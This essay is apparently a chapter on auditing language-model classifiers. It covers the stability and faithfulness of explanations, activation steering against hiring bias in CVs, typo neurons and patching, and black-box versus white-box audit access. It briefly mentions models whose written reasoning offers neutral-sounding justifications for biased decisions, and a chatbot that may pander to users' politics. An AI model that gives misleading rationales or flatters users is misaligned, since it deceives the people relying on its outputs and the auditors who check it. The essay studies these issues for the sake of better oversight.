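An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when the input changes slightly. It is faithful if it identifies what the model used. A tool that highlighted the first word of every message would be stable but wouldn't show what the model used. A typo in "refund" might make a classifier rely on "unacceptable" instead, and then a faithful explanation has to change. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction when they warn that a model can be "stably misleading".

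Concern about stability is older than today's language models. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured it by searching near an input $x$ for the point $x'$ where the explanation $e$ changes most for the size of the edit:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}.$$

Researchers added slight noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's probability for its answer barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. In a photograph of a dog, a barely visible change moved the probability of "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient-based map of the important pixels. White-box access therefore didn't prevent the problem, although gradient methods were generally more stable than methods that query the model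 with altered inputs.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. They answered that it depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer debugging a classifier needs to see every influence on a particular prediction, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone who wants to learn about the subject, such as which symptoms predict a disease, needs the features the model uses consistently.

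Faithfulness is harder to measure than stability, because nobody has a list of what actually determined the model's output to compare with the explanation. A common test deletes the highlighted words and checks that the probability falls. This is nearly circular for occlusion, which computes its scores by deleting words. A vendor can do better by training a classifier on messages in which an invented code always marks a complaint, and checking that the tool highlights the code. A buyer can't train the model, but can use the explanation to predict the effect of natural edits that weren't used to produce it. If the tool highlights "Denver", replacing it with "Dallas" should change the output more than rewording the rest of the sentence.

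### From a hiring gap to a direction inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can edit those as well as the text. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) begins with a behavioural test. The researchers gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender and asked whether to offer an interview. Interview rates differed little when the prompt was simple and included an instruction not to discriminate. When the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. These differences appeared in several open models and in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since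 replaced.

Another test used anonymised CVs and varied only the line naming the candidate's college alumni group. The colleges included Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. The line biased the models' decisions, but behaviour alone didn't show why, because colleges also differ in prestige, location and academic focus. The researchers could match them only roughly.

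To investigate, they turned to open models, whose activations they could edit:

1. They ran each model on a separate set of artificial decision problems that signalled people's race or gender by names, pronouns or direct statements, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction $u$ of length 1 in the space of activations.
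3. They found the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model read the real CVs, they moved each activation vector $h$ to the midpoint:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - b)\,u.$$

If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, every vector ends up at 2 along it and otherwise stays the same.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all. It also significantly reduced the effect of the college line. The race direction came from problems unrelated to these CVs, so the result is good evidence that the models were treating the college partly as a sign of race. Karvonen and Marks call it their strongest evidence but concede that they can't definitively isolate race as the only cause. The direction may also carry other things the models associate with race.

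Reading the models' written reasoning would not have settled the question, because it contained neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions. The edit slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

Changing the input is sometimes enough to find the cue. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese CVs, found that removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the models' preference for women, while telling them to ignore name and gender did not. Removing the name caused no score differences unrelated to gender, so the test identified the cue without access to the models' internals. A candidate's college is harder to remove, because employers have legitimate reasons to read about education.

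### What internal evidence can miss

Editing inside a network again requires choosing a replacement, and zero is not a neutral choice, just as a mask token is not neutral in a sentence. Karvonen and Marks first set the race and gender directions to zero, but this left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give a valid answer. They moved the activations to the midpoint instead because it did less damage.

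Finding a component that responds to a perturbation doesn't show that handling the perturbation is its job. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They picked out the 0.5% of neurons whose activity rose most when a definition contained a typo, and called them typo neurons. They chose typo heads, which are attention heads, in a similar way. Then they disabled each set and measured accuracy again, with randomly chosen components for comparison:

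| Model | Disabled | Clean definitions (% correct) | Definitions with a typo (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Nothing | 100 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random neurons | 98 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Typo neurons | 84 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Nothing | 100 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Random heads | 35 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Typo heads | 69 | 67 |

Without the typo neurons, the small model scored 13 points lower on misspelled definitions and 16 points lower on clean ones. These neurons evidently help process words in general, which may include repairing typos. In the large model, the typo heads mattered less than heads picked at random. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, so an unlucky draw of random heads could explain part of that result. They also concede that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

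Activation patching gives more direct evidence. As *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, a researcher runs the model on a clean input, saves one component's activations, and copies them into a run on a corrupted version of the input. If this restores the right answer, the component has a causal role. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) used patching to study word order in Hindi and Malayalam, where speakers can reorder phrases without changing a sentence's meaning. Reordering the phrases in Hindi maths questions lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 76.3% to 61.8% with one type of prompt. Patching the middle layers restored the model's reasoning the most, which narrows the search but doesn't show what those layers compute.

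A component's effect can also depend on the prompt. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, gave small models facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and found a direction that represented how the colours and people were paired. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same edit along this direction, at the same strength, pushed the model's choice opposite ways in two prompt formats, which also used different colours as answers. An engineer who labelled the direction using the first format would have predicted the wrong effect in the second. Karvonen and Marks guarded against this by taking their directions from artificial problems and testing them on real CVs. They note that other researchers' earlier attempt to edit out racial bias halved it but carried over poorly to new prompt templates.

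### How much access an auditor needs

Neither the airline nor most outside auditors can run these internal experiments on a vendor's model. Casper and colleagues argue that audits without this access are inadequate. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think to try. They can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the fault. A system may also pass statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased.

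Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries can turn up examples of pandering, but a failure to find any proves little. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small classifier to guess a user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on politics. But a better classifier might succeed, and even then the chatbot may register a user's politics without acting on them. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis up to large models.

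Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the finished model. An auditor can learn how the system behaves only from the finished model, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 100 versions of BERT. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access to the finished model as the minimum for any audit, and compare this kind of testing to crash-testing a car. Black-box access lets the vendor keep its trade secrets, and the same test works on every vendor's product.

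The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not sufficient in every context. Citing Casper and colleagues, they note that it may not show how to correct a fault, and they add that it can't reveal what the developers intended. Casper and colleagues want auditors to query the system as well as look inside it.

Casper and colleagues want white-box access, along with documents and training data, whenever an audit calls for close scrutiny, and they think technical and legal safeguards can keep the risk of leaks low. Cen and Alur would instead start with queries, work out what evidence the legal question requires, and add only the access needed to get it. They use the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of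 each sex and race. Because the law concerns outcomes, Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues would still worry about a tool that selected all groups at similar rates for bad reasons, but this audit isn't designed to detect those reasons.

They also differ on how far to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur describe black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is too strong, and their own paper lists manipulation by developers as an unsolved problem. In the hiring study, simple tests found almost no bias in models that turned out to be biased under realistic prompts. Those outputs were genuine but poorly predicted behaviour in practice, which supports Casper and colleagues. However, a better black-box test exposed the bias, including in commercial models whose activations the researchers couldn't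 see. They needed the activations to investigate the college effect and to reduce the bias.

Auditors may be able to get more than query access without receiving a full copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run their own analyses on the developer's servers, or inviting them to a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors visit power plants. Designing remote access that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem. The airline could ask for something narrower, such as a contract clause requiring the vendor to run a specified internal test and report the result. It would have to take some of that report on trust, but it could check some of it. For example, if the vendor claims to have edited out the influence of city names, the airline can swap the cities in new messages and see whether the labels still change.
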